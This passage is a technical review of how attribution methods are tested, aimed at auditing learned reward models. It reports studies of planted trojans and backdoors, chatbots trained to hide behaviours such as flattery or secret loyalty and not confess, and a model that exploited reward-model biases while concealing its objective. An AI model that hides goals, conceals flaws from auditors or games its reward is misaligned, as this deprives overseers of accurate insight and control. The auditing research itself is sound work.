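Song and colleagues also give a simple theoretical example in which an input has two pixels and the label always equals the first. A method that names the first pixel for every model gets the best possible ROAR score, even for a model that uses only the second, because removing the first pixel leaves nothing useful for predicting the label. ROAR measures how much information about the label a removal destroys, which depends on the data as much as on the model. Retraining can even restore some of that information, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes.

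ROAR is a poor choice for an auditor with one fixed reward model because it requires training a new reward model for every attribution method and level of feature removal. A developer could learn more from these retrained models about the preference data than about the model already in use.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more modest requirement. An attribution that stays the same when the model changes completely cannot explain the model. They tested this in two ways:

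- They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the attributions before and after.
- They trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights image regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of gradient saliency produces sharp, attractive maps by discarding negative signals on the way back through the network. The maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector.

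Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution remained similar. But the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map whatever the network does. Similarly, words with large numbers in their embeddings might get large attributions from any text model.

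Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images partly explains the earlier failures. When an image shows a handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing a map could sensibly highlight, so even a good method may produce similar maps for a trained and a random network. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each input combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients.

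This answers the strongest version of the charge against guided backpropagation, but it also casts doubt on the test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task, and doesn't show that the method fails everywhere.

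Passing a weight-randomization check proves very little. Random numbers generated with the model's weights as the seed would pass, because they would change whenever the weights changed. An auditor can still run the check on gradient attributions with little computation by giving the reward model a random final layer. The check is hardly worth running on LIME and SHAP, because they depend only on the model's outputs, which will almost certainly change.

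### Hiding the answer in a long prompt

Researchers can test an attribution method on an input built so that only a few words should matter, because they then know roughly which words should get credit. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence containing an invented password in long passages of unrelated prose and asked a language model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they ran attribution methods on the answer. Only the instructions, the password sentence and the question should get credit, so they measured the share of the total attribution score that fell on those parts.

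In prompts of 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods put between 94 and 99 per cent of their score on irrelevant text for the two models tested at that length. Zhang and colleagues' own method, attention bias optimisation, learns how much extra attention each token needs to make the answer more likely. It did better, but still put about 85 per cent on irrelevant text.

These numbers are less bad than they seem because the relevant parts made up only 0.72 per cent of the longest prompts. A method that scored every token equally would put over 99 per cent of its total score on irrelevant text. The table compares several methods with equal scoring, using the results for Mistral-7B.

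| Method | Share on relevant text, 1,000 tokens | Multiple of equal scoring | Share on relevant text, 10,000 tokens | Multiple of equal scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scoring | 7.2% | 1.0 | 0.72% | 1.0 |
| Gradient size | 10.2% | 1.4 | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 15.5% | 2.2 | 3.7% | 5.2 |
| AT2 (learned from attention) | 20.4% | 2.8 | 5.6% | 7.8 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% | 6.3 | 15.4% | 21.4 |

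Relative to equal scoring, every method in the table did better on the longer prompts, although Zhang and colleagues describe the falling shares as a collapse at long lengths. The shares fall because thousands of irrelevant tokens each get a little credit, which adds up.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts. With 90 per cent of the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B still answered correctly 56 per cent of the time when the remaining tokens were chosen by AT2 score, 41 per cent when they were chosen by gradient size, and 3.6 per cent when all tokens were scored equally, which gives no guidance on what to keep. The rankings were clearly useful, even though most of the total score was in the wrong place. An auditor can therefore trust the highest-ranked tokens with some confidence, but should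 not report the sum of the scores over a long passage as that passage's contribution.

The password test doesn't transfer directly to reward models. It assumes that the unrelated prose has no influence on the answer, which is plausible when a model only has to copy a word. But unrelated prose in a response probably lowers the reward, so an attribution that assigned it no influence would be wrong. To test attributions against a known cause, researchers have to train that cause into the reward model, as they do when they plant flaws in models.

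### Comparing attributions with interventions

A more direct test is to change each feature, measure the effect, and check whether the attributions predicted it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Their features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations as a few active features, which people can often name.

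In one test, researchers trained a simple linear classifier on features inside GPT-2 to tell positive from negative film reviews, and explained the classifier with SHAP. They then selected 116 features that were active in at least 5 per cent of the sentences and had some weight in the classifier. They increased each one's activation in GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

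The rank correlation between a feature's average SHAP value and the size of its effect was 0.256, which is weak but statistically significant. For the direction of the effect, it was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network gave similar results, with 0.279 for size and no significant correlation for direction. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was not evidence that they had identified the causes.

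The design accounts for some of the failure, because SHAP explained the classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier would do badly if GPT-2 used the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people use such attributions to draw conclusions about the language model. An auditor of a reward model can avoid this mismatch by explaining and measuring the same reward.

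The result for direction probably has a more mundane cause. In a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value for one sentence is

weight × (activation in this sentence − average activation in the baseline set)

Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 sentences from the same source as the baseline set. Activations above and below the average then largely cancel. The result is the weight times a small difference between two sample averages, and the sign of that difference is random. The SHAP values for length under the earlier reward r = 2L would average zero for the same reason. The classifier's raw weights, which involve no averaging, had a correlation of 0.410 with direction.

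Xie and Al-Moubayed instead compared each sentence's own SHAP values with the effects of switching off the features active in that sentence. The correlation was 0.20 with size and 0.14 with direction, so SHAP carried some information about direction, but not much.

Their experiment with edited sentences tested whether SHAP scores could pick out the features whose activation had changed. They added a positive or negative clause to neutral sentences, or deleted the one emotional word from other sentences. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. Attribution divides credit among the things that are present, so an auditor who suspects that a reward model penalises a *missing* element, such as a disclaimer, should probably add the element and compare the rewards.

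### A definition with two conditions

Deletion tests can fail because the attribution is wrong or because the model has never seen text with holes in it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, separate these causes in a definition. They call an attribution faithful only relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and it has to meet two conditions:

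- **Agreement.** For every intervention in the family, the effect that the attribution predicts differs from the measured effect by at most ξ.
- **Validity.** The model's training covered the kind of input or internal state that the interventions produce.

Whether an attribution passes a faithfulness test can depend on the family of interventions used. Under the earlier reward for replies to complaints, r(a, b) = 3a + 5b − 4ab, a reply with both an apology (a) and a solution (b) scores 4. Deleting the apology raises the reward by 1. Occlusion's value of −1 for the apology predicts this exactly, but the Shapley value of +1 predicts a fall of 1, so it is off by 2. Deleting both phrases lowers the reward by 4. The Shapley values, 1 and 3, predict this exactly, but occlusion's values, −1 and +1, predict no change, so they are off by 4. With a tolerance of 0.5, occlusion agrees only with the single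 deletion and the Shapley values agree only with the double deletion.

Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods tend to fail the agreement condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people care about the effect of removing a word entirely. They argue that LIME-style and SHAP-style methods tend to fail the validity condition because the model is unfamiliar with the words or symbols used to represent absence. Their solution is to train their language model, Steerling-8B, on text in which a special symbol hides some of the words, so that the model learns that the symbol marks a missing word.

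The definition suits a team that trains models this way. Few existing reward models would meet it with deletion as the intervention, but it is still a good standard. Ordinary reward models are trained mostly on complete, fluent responses, so edits that keep a response complete and fluent come closest to being valid. A developer could also fine-tune the reward model on text with hidden words, but would then be auditing a slightly different model.

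### Adapting the tests to a reward model

A brief search found no published deletion test of LIME or SHAP on a modern reward model, though such tests exist for other language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) scores LIME and KernelSHAP by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaging over three random seeds because both methods rely on sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes LIME and a gradient-based Shapley method in tests on six models.

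*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) is the closest study to the reward-model case. It examines decision models, which read a text and return probabilities for a fixed set of answers in one pass, without generating text. A reward model works in much the same way, except that it returns a single score. LIME and KernelSHAP both beat random rankings on these models. Delaunay also used yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs to check how well KernelSHAP's additive formula fitted the model's outputs on altered versions of the text. The median fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.03 for probabilities and 0.33 for log-odds. The two figures are not directly comparable, but both are low. A ranking can therefore beat chance even when the formula behind it describes the model badly. An auditor who runs KernelSHAP can compute this fit with essentially no extra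 computation.

As with gradients, the auditor should use the reward margin, which equals the log-odds of the preference, rather than the probability. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Using the margin makes the test more sensitive but doesn't necessarily improve the attributions. Delaunay found that running KernelSHAP on log-odds gave no consistent benefit on natural text. It helped when either of two cues was enough for a decision and hurt when the decision needed both.

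Rewards also differ from class probabilities in that negative attributions matter as much as positive ones. Deleting the words with the most negative scores should raise the reward, and the auditor should test this separately.

Replacements need to match the original words in length and fluency. If a reward model gives 0.01 points per word, deleting any 60 of 300 words lowers the reward by 0.6 points through length alone, so the drop mixes length bias with the importance of the deleted words. Many implementations therefore put a filler token in each gap, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes. This keeps the length stable, but Delaunay avoids placeholders because they don't appear in ordinary language models' pre-training data. Having another language model fill the gaps with plausible words of similar length avoids both problems but creates a smaller one, because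 the new words may restore the meaning of the old ones. If one apology replaces another, the reward will hardly change, even if apologies strongly affect it. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the edited responses to check that the meaning changed.

If an attribution picks out whole phrases, the random control should replace random phrases of the same lengths, not scattered words. The blurring experiments suggest that removing a connected block does more damage than removing scattered pieces, and this is probably true of text as well.

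A single preference pair is not enough to test faithfulness. In the worked example, the attribution beat random deletion by 0.3 points. If that gain varies by about 0.5 from pair to pair, 0.3 on one pair could easily be luck. An average of 0.3 over 100 pairs would have a standard error of 0.05, so the effect would be real, though still small next to the 1.5-point drop from random deletion.

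## Models with planted flaws

Researchers can get around the lack of a known correct attribution by planting a flaw. They train a model to rely on some feature, confirm that it does, and test whether someone who doesn't know about the feature can find it with an explanation method. In these experiments, attribution has been fairly good at picking important features out of a short list, but poor at revealing a flaw that nobody suspected.

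### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. They recreated this situation by adding one of three signals to a single class of training images: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They used hand X-rays (from which the network estimates bone age), knee X-rays, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

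A network may ignore a signal in its training data, so the team first measured each network's reliance. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the altered class c. Then they added the signal and counted how many of these images moved into that class:

spurious score = P(network predicts c with the signal added, given that it did not predict c without it)

If 1,000 X-rays start outside the class and adding the tag moves 900 of them into it, the score is 0.9. A network counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This test needs no attribution, but only someone who already suspects the signal can run it.

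The team then compared attribution maps from flawed and normal networks in three ways:

- **Known signal.** How closely does the flawed network's map for an image with the signal match an ideal map that highlights only the signal? A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal.** How similar are the two networks' maps for an image without the signal? A high score is bad, because the flawed network then looks normal.
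- **False alarm.** How similar are the two networks' maps for an image with the signal? A high score is bad here too, because the normal network then looks flawed.

All three use structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays.

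| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known | Blur, unknown | Blur, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Every method highlighted the planted tag and stripes reasonably well, but none highlighted the planted blur, even though the researchers knew to look for it. This is discouraging for reward models, because length and tone are spread across a whole response, much as blur is spread across a whole image, while a tag sits in one place.

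Guided backpropagation scored best on the known tag but worst on false alarms. This fits the 2018 randomisation checks, in which its maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. The other methods also produced false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, the normal network's gradient map scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal map for the tag, while the flawed network's map scored 0.71, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

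The paper's claim about unknown signals is harder to judge from these numbers. For three of the four methods, the maps for images without the tag had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three datasets, which is weak or barely above weak on the paper's scale. So the flawed network's maps differed from the normal network's. But any two separately trained networks will produce somewhat different maps, and the paper doesn't report how similar the maps of two normal networks are. An engineer with a single network would have nothing to compare its maps with anyway.

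A simpler reason to accept the claim is that attribution cannot credit a tag that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on an artificial patch and mistook sheep without the patch for cows. GradCAM could not show the cause of the error because the patch was missing from the test image.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to compute attributions for inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the class associated with that signal. The second condition does not apply to a reward model, which has only one output, but the first does. An auditor who suspects that a reward model gives apologies higher scores needs responses that contain them. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor depends on the sample happening to include the relevant feature, as it did when LIME put weight on "Posting"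 in the newsgroup classifier.

All of this concerns images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who found that how well an attribution method worked depended on the task, the dataset and the planted signal.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people can use the maps, which similarity scores don't measure. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants looked at a dog breed classifier's outputs and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

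Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that most influenced the output, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
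|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for, and that SmoothGrad didn't work even for people who did.

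The SmoothGrad results are a little better than that summary suggests. Without a warning, participants shown SmoothGrad gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, one point lower than they gave the normal model and one point lower than the control group gave the flawed one. But medians on a five-point scale are crude, and a difference of one point may not mean much, since participants who got a warning and no explanation rated the flawed model one point higher than the normal one. A median of 3 would also not have been low enough to stop a hospital from using the model.

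### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, agreed that people may miss a model's flaw when they look at an attribution map. They tested whether the map still contains information about the flaw by replacing the person with a trained classifier.

For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise), 100 flawed and 100 normal networks were trained to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. A classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then labelled individual explanations from the remaining 60 networks as coming from a flawed or a normal network. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this task, so guessing gives 0.5.

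The classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other when it used heatmaps from integrated gradients. On the second dataset, it was nearly perfect even for images that didn't contain the signal and didn't belong to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the flaw in these heatmaps.

An attribution can contain evidence of a flaw even when the spurious signal is absent from the image, apparently because learning the signal changes how a network processes other images too. However, the classifier was trained on 70 networks with the flaw it was meant to detect, so the flaw was unknown only to a human observer. To copy this approach, a developer would have to train dozens of reward models with a particular bias and dozens without it to test for that one bias. A developer who can specify the bias that precisely can test for it directly with far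 less work.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the earlier measures. When they replaced the heatmaps with random noise, the noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect heatmap scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the measure probably depends heavily on how the maps are scaled. The measure may also account for part of the gap between the tag and the blur, since an ideal map for the blur covers the whole background. But attribution doesn't look much better in the ratings by 200 people, which don't depend on image similarity.

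### Triggers in plain view

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attribution works well once somebody has found an input on which the model fails. It used trojans, which are planted flaws that make a model give an unexpected output whenever a certain trigger appears. One trigger, a smiley-face patch, made an image classifier label 95.8 per cent of images as bullfrogs.

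They gave 16 attribution methods images containing the trigger patch and measured the correlation between each attribution map and the patch's true position. They also tested an edge detector for comparison. They used 100 images and two networks.

Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Gradient saliency, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did not make that list. (Occlusion also revealed that a learned reward function for the Atari game Seaquest depended on the score display.)

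The scoring may favour occlusion, because the true position is marked as a solid square and occlusion also covers solid blocks. A gradient map that highlights only the outline of a smiley face gets a low correlation, although a person would find the patch at once. Casper and colleagues also note that occlusion works poorly on very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together. Their trojans were probably easier to find than ordinary flaws, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output.

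Most of the paper concerns a different approach, generating images that set off the flaw, which doesn't require an existing example of it. People who saw the generated images had to choose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they chose correctly less than half the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. That is a weak result for a multiple-choice test, but these methods can at least suggest a trigger that isn't in the auditor's data.

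### Hidden rules over ten fields

The best evidence for attribution comes from a benchmark of language models. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The models decided whether to buy a car, watch a film, or violate a policy. Each input described the case with ten named fields, five numeric and five binary. For cars, these included price, year, brand and condition.

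Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A simple rule was "yes if the car is used". A larger tree might check the price first and then, depending on the result, the year or the brand. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95 per cent of test cases.

An auditing agent, GPT-5.1, then saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions, along with the output of at most one tool, and guessed the rule. GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is the share of the model's decisions on those inputs that the guess predicted correctly. The field score (F1) combines the share of named fields that are in the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the agent named. If a rule uses four fields and the agent names two of them plus a wrong one, the shares are 2/3 and 1/2, and the field score is 0.57.

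Zhong and colleagues didn't want to credit a tool for information the agent could have gotten by asking the model, so they trained some models to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and some to give no explanation. The table shows results for the models that give no explanation, which are the closest match to a reward model because it returns only a number.

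| Extra information for the agent | Accuracy | Field score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words, as if each layer were the last. Circuit tracing builds a graph of how internal features pass influence from the input to the output. Neither of these methods nor sparse autoencoders gave a reliable gain, but relevance patching and gradients helped in all three groups of models.

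The gains in accuracy are small. The 90 per cent intervals are about plus or minus 2 points, so the intervals for gradients and for the unaided agent overlap. The comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests, because every agent worked on the same models and inputs. The gains in the field score are much clearer, and they were larger for complicated rules. When the rule used four fields, relevance patching raised the field score from 34.0 to 56.7 per cent, but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. A tree with four fields has 15 branching points, and an agent that knows which fields matter still has to work out the threshold at each point.

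For comparison, Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that uses no language model and has no access to the network's internals. It generates many random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and combines their votes. Its accuracy was 77.1 per cent and its field score was 68.0 per cent. Knowing the general form of the rule therefore improved accuracy nearly as much as seeing the gradients did. An auditor of a reward model doesn't know the form of the model's rule, so they couldn't build a direct equivalent of this program.

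When models explained their true rule, the agent that read the explanation did best, with an accuracy of 81.8 per cent. When the explanations were false, reading them lowered accuracy to 73.1 per cent, below the unaided agent's 75.0 per cent. The agent using relevance patching still reached 78.7 per cent, and it didn't name the fields from the false explanation unusually often. This is an advantage of attribution over asking the model, although nobody trained these models to deceive the attribution method as well.

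### How relevance patching works

Relevance patching approximates activation patching with less computation. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the second run into the first, and records how much the output changes. This intervenes on the model directly, but it requires a separate run for each component.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once using gradients. If n is the activation of a component and L is the output of interest, the estimated effect is

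(n in the second run − n in the first run) · ∂L/∂n

This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but replacing an activation can be too large a change for a gradient to predict. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The coefficient comes from an ordinary backward pass that treats certain parts of the network as constants.

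GELU, a function that many language models apply to their internal values, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At x = −0.75, Φ(x) is 0.227 and the output is −0.17, so replacing x with 0 raises the output by 0.17. Attribution patching predicts almost no change because GELU's curve is almost flat at −0.75. Relevance patching holds Φ(x) fixed at 0.227 and correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. Its predictions are only approximate for replacement values other than zero.

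Another rule handles parts of the network that multiply two values. If the output is xy, multiplying each input by its gradient gives xy for each input, so the total is twice the output. Relevance patching instead gives each input xy/2, much as the Shapley value splits an interaction that occlusion counts twice.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on sentences in which a model has to work out who received an object. In GPT-2 Large, relevance patching's estimates for the feed-forward layers had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. This is one of the paper's most favourable comparisons for relevance patching, but it did better across all eight models they tested.

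Zhong and colleagues run the modified backward pass all the way to the words of a single input, rather than comparing two inputs, and add up the absolute values of the word scores in each field. For a used BMW, condition, the only field in the rule, scored 7.85, ahead of price at 6.82 and year at 4.80. These scores have no sign, so the agent had to infer from the examples whether being used counted for or against a car.

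### What the tools were measuring

To find out why most of the internal tools failed, Zhong and colleagues collected each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores three factors explained. The first column below gives the share explained by the field being scored, such as brand or colour. The second gives the extra share explained by the field's value, and the third gives the extra share explained by whether the field was in the model's rule.

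| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient saliency | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An auditor cares only about the last column. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, and would have been similar for a model with a completely different rule. A sparse autoencoder's feature for BMW may be strongly active because the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. Gradients have an advantage because they measure how the output responds to an input, while a feature's activation only shows that the model represents that input.

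Ranking sparse autoencoder features by their gradients explained almost nothing, although it should have combined both strengths. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the features don't split up the gradient well. The method also depended on automatic descriptions of the features, and the descriptions of the highest-ranked features hardly ever mentioned cars.

High attribution to an internal feature can also mislead even when the feature affects the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with a planted backdoor, a trigger that made them continue in French. In one model, three features near the output ranked among the top 20 by attribution for 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts. According to the paper, such late features can score highly because they help produce the French words, even when changing them does not control the backdoor. In a reward model, a feature close to the final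 score might likewise rank highly for every response without showing what in the text led to the reward.

### A short list or an open search

The X-ray and decision-rule experiments seem to have opposite results for gradients, but their tasks are very different. In *Pando*, the auditor has a list of ten candidate fields and knows that the rule uses only a few of them. There are 385 ways to choose one to four fields from ten. In the X-ray experiment, the flaw could be anything about an image, including a blur that no list of regions would contain.

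Every input in *Pando* also gives a brand, a price and a condition, so the agent has a score for the decisive field in each of the ten examples and can average over them. By contrast, the engineer with the X-rays may never see one with a tag. GPT-5.1 also has a much easier job than a person looking at a heatmap for signs that something is wrong, because it receives a ranked list of fields and is told that high scores suggest relevance.

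An auditor of a reward model could get the benefits of a short list by writing down candidate features before running any attribution. This works best for features that occupy particular words, such as apologies, disclaimers or compliments to the user, because the auditor can add up the scores of those words, as Zhong and colleagues did for fields. It doesn't work for length, and it can't reveal a feature that nobody listed.

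The benchmark is also easier than a real audit in other ways. The models are small and the rules are short, with sharp thresholds. Zhong and colleagues sampled the numerical fields uniformly from their ranges, apparently independently, so their cars lack the correlations that make length and formatting hard to separate. They tested gradients and relevance patching but not LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients. They also let a coding agent spend about 25 hours and $600 improving the auditor. Over 78 versions, the agent raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7 to 82.7 per cent but found no new source of information about the rules.

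The limit of ten examples also matters. With only three examples, the agent given relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the unaided agent, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. An auditor who can query a model freely may not need attribution. Zhong and colleagues found out which fields each model used by changing one field at a time, 10,000 times each, and checking whether the decision changed. The auditor of a reward model can usually run a similar test for every feature on a list of candidates. Attribution is more useful for drawing up or shortening that list when each test takes effort, such as rewriting responses by hand.

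### Audits with no list

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 chatbots to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to them. An AI agent investigated each chatbot in an open search and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

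The most helpful tools had a second model write varied prompts for the target. The best of these, which had the target continue plain text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0 per cent. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit, as in *Pando*. None of the tools attributed outputs to input words, so the benchmark doesn't test feature attribution directly. It does show that an agent can fail to benefit from useful evidence. Some tools produced good clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the agent didn't use those tools enough, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis.

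Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which a language model added chocolate to recipes, is more relevant to reward models. The organisers taught the model false claims about biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of these supposed biases. It also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model, and three of them discovered its hidden objective.

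The three teams that found the planted flaw had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth, which failed, could only chat with the model. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to draw out what the model had learned. One prompt had the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to conceal the flaw only in the assistant's messages.

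Sparse autoencoders were more useful here than in the two benchmarks, probably because the teams could follow up a suggestive feature by searching the training data for documents on the same subject. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour are easier to audit than those trained on examples of it, and this model was trained on many such documents. A flawed reward model usually learns its biases from preference pairs rather than from documents that describe them, and it cannot answer questions about those biases.

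## Saliency maps of reward functions in gridworlds and Atari games

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined reward functions for simple games. They looked for flaws that had arisen in training, unlike the flaws researchers had planted in the X-ray classifiers and the decision-rule models. Their main tool was the saliency map, another name for an attribution map.

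They expect reward functions to be easier to understand than policies, because a goal is often simpler than the steps that lead to it. A passenger may know that a driver is heading to the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

To the best of their knowledge, nobody had applied neural network interpretability methods to reward functions before. This is nearly right, though *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) had included occlusion maps of learned Atari rewards in an appendix, to illustrate the rewards rather than to look for flaws.

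The reward models had an easy task because they learned from the true reward for every move in an expert policy's games instead of from preference pairs. This makes the flaws more surprising, but it also means the results may not carry over to reward models trained on preferences.

### A reward for hiding the goal

The first environment was a gridworld, a small board where an agent moves from square to square. One goal appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for any other move. The reward model received two greyscale pictures of the board, s before the move and s′ after it.

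An agent that reaches the goal covers it, so the goal isn't visible in s′, the state after the move. The environment's code therefore computes the reward by finding the goal in s, the state before the move, and checking whether the agent is on that square in s′. But gradient saliency was far larger for the pixels of s′ than for those of s, so the learned reward was very unlikely to be following this rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it gave 0 if a goal was visible in s′ and 1 otherwise. The two rules always agree in training because there is only one goal and only the agent can hide it.

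They tested the guess on pictures they had made by hand:

| Picture after the move | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| no goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| agent on one goal, another goal visible | 1 | close to 0 |
| many goals visible | 1 | negative |

The first two results match the guess. The third differs from the predicted 0, which suggests that the model subtracts more when more goals are visible. The saliency map had shown only which picture mattered. The researchers had to work out the rule from their knowledge of the game, then use the hand-made pictures to confirm and refine it.

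### The ball in Breakout and the score in Seaquest

In the Atari games, the reward model received the four most recent frames and had to output 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues switched to occlusion, blurring one region at a time, because the objects in these games cover many neighbouring pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the ball's position usually had the most effect on the reward. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display usually had the most effect.

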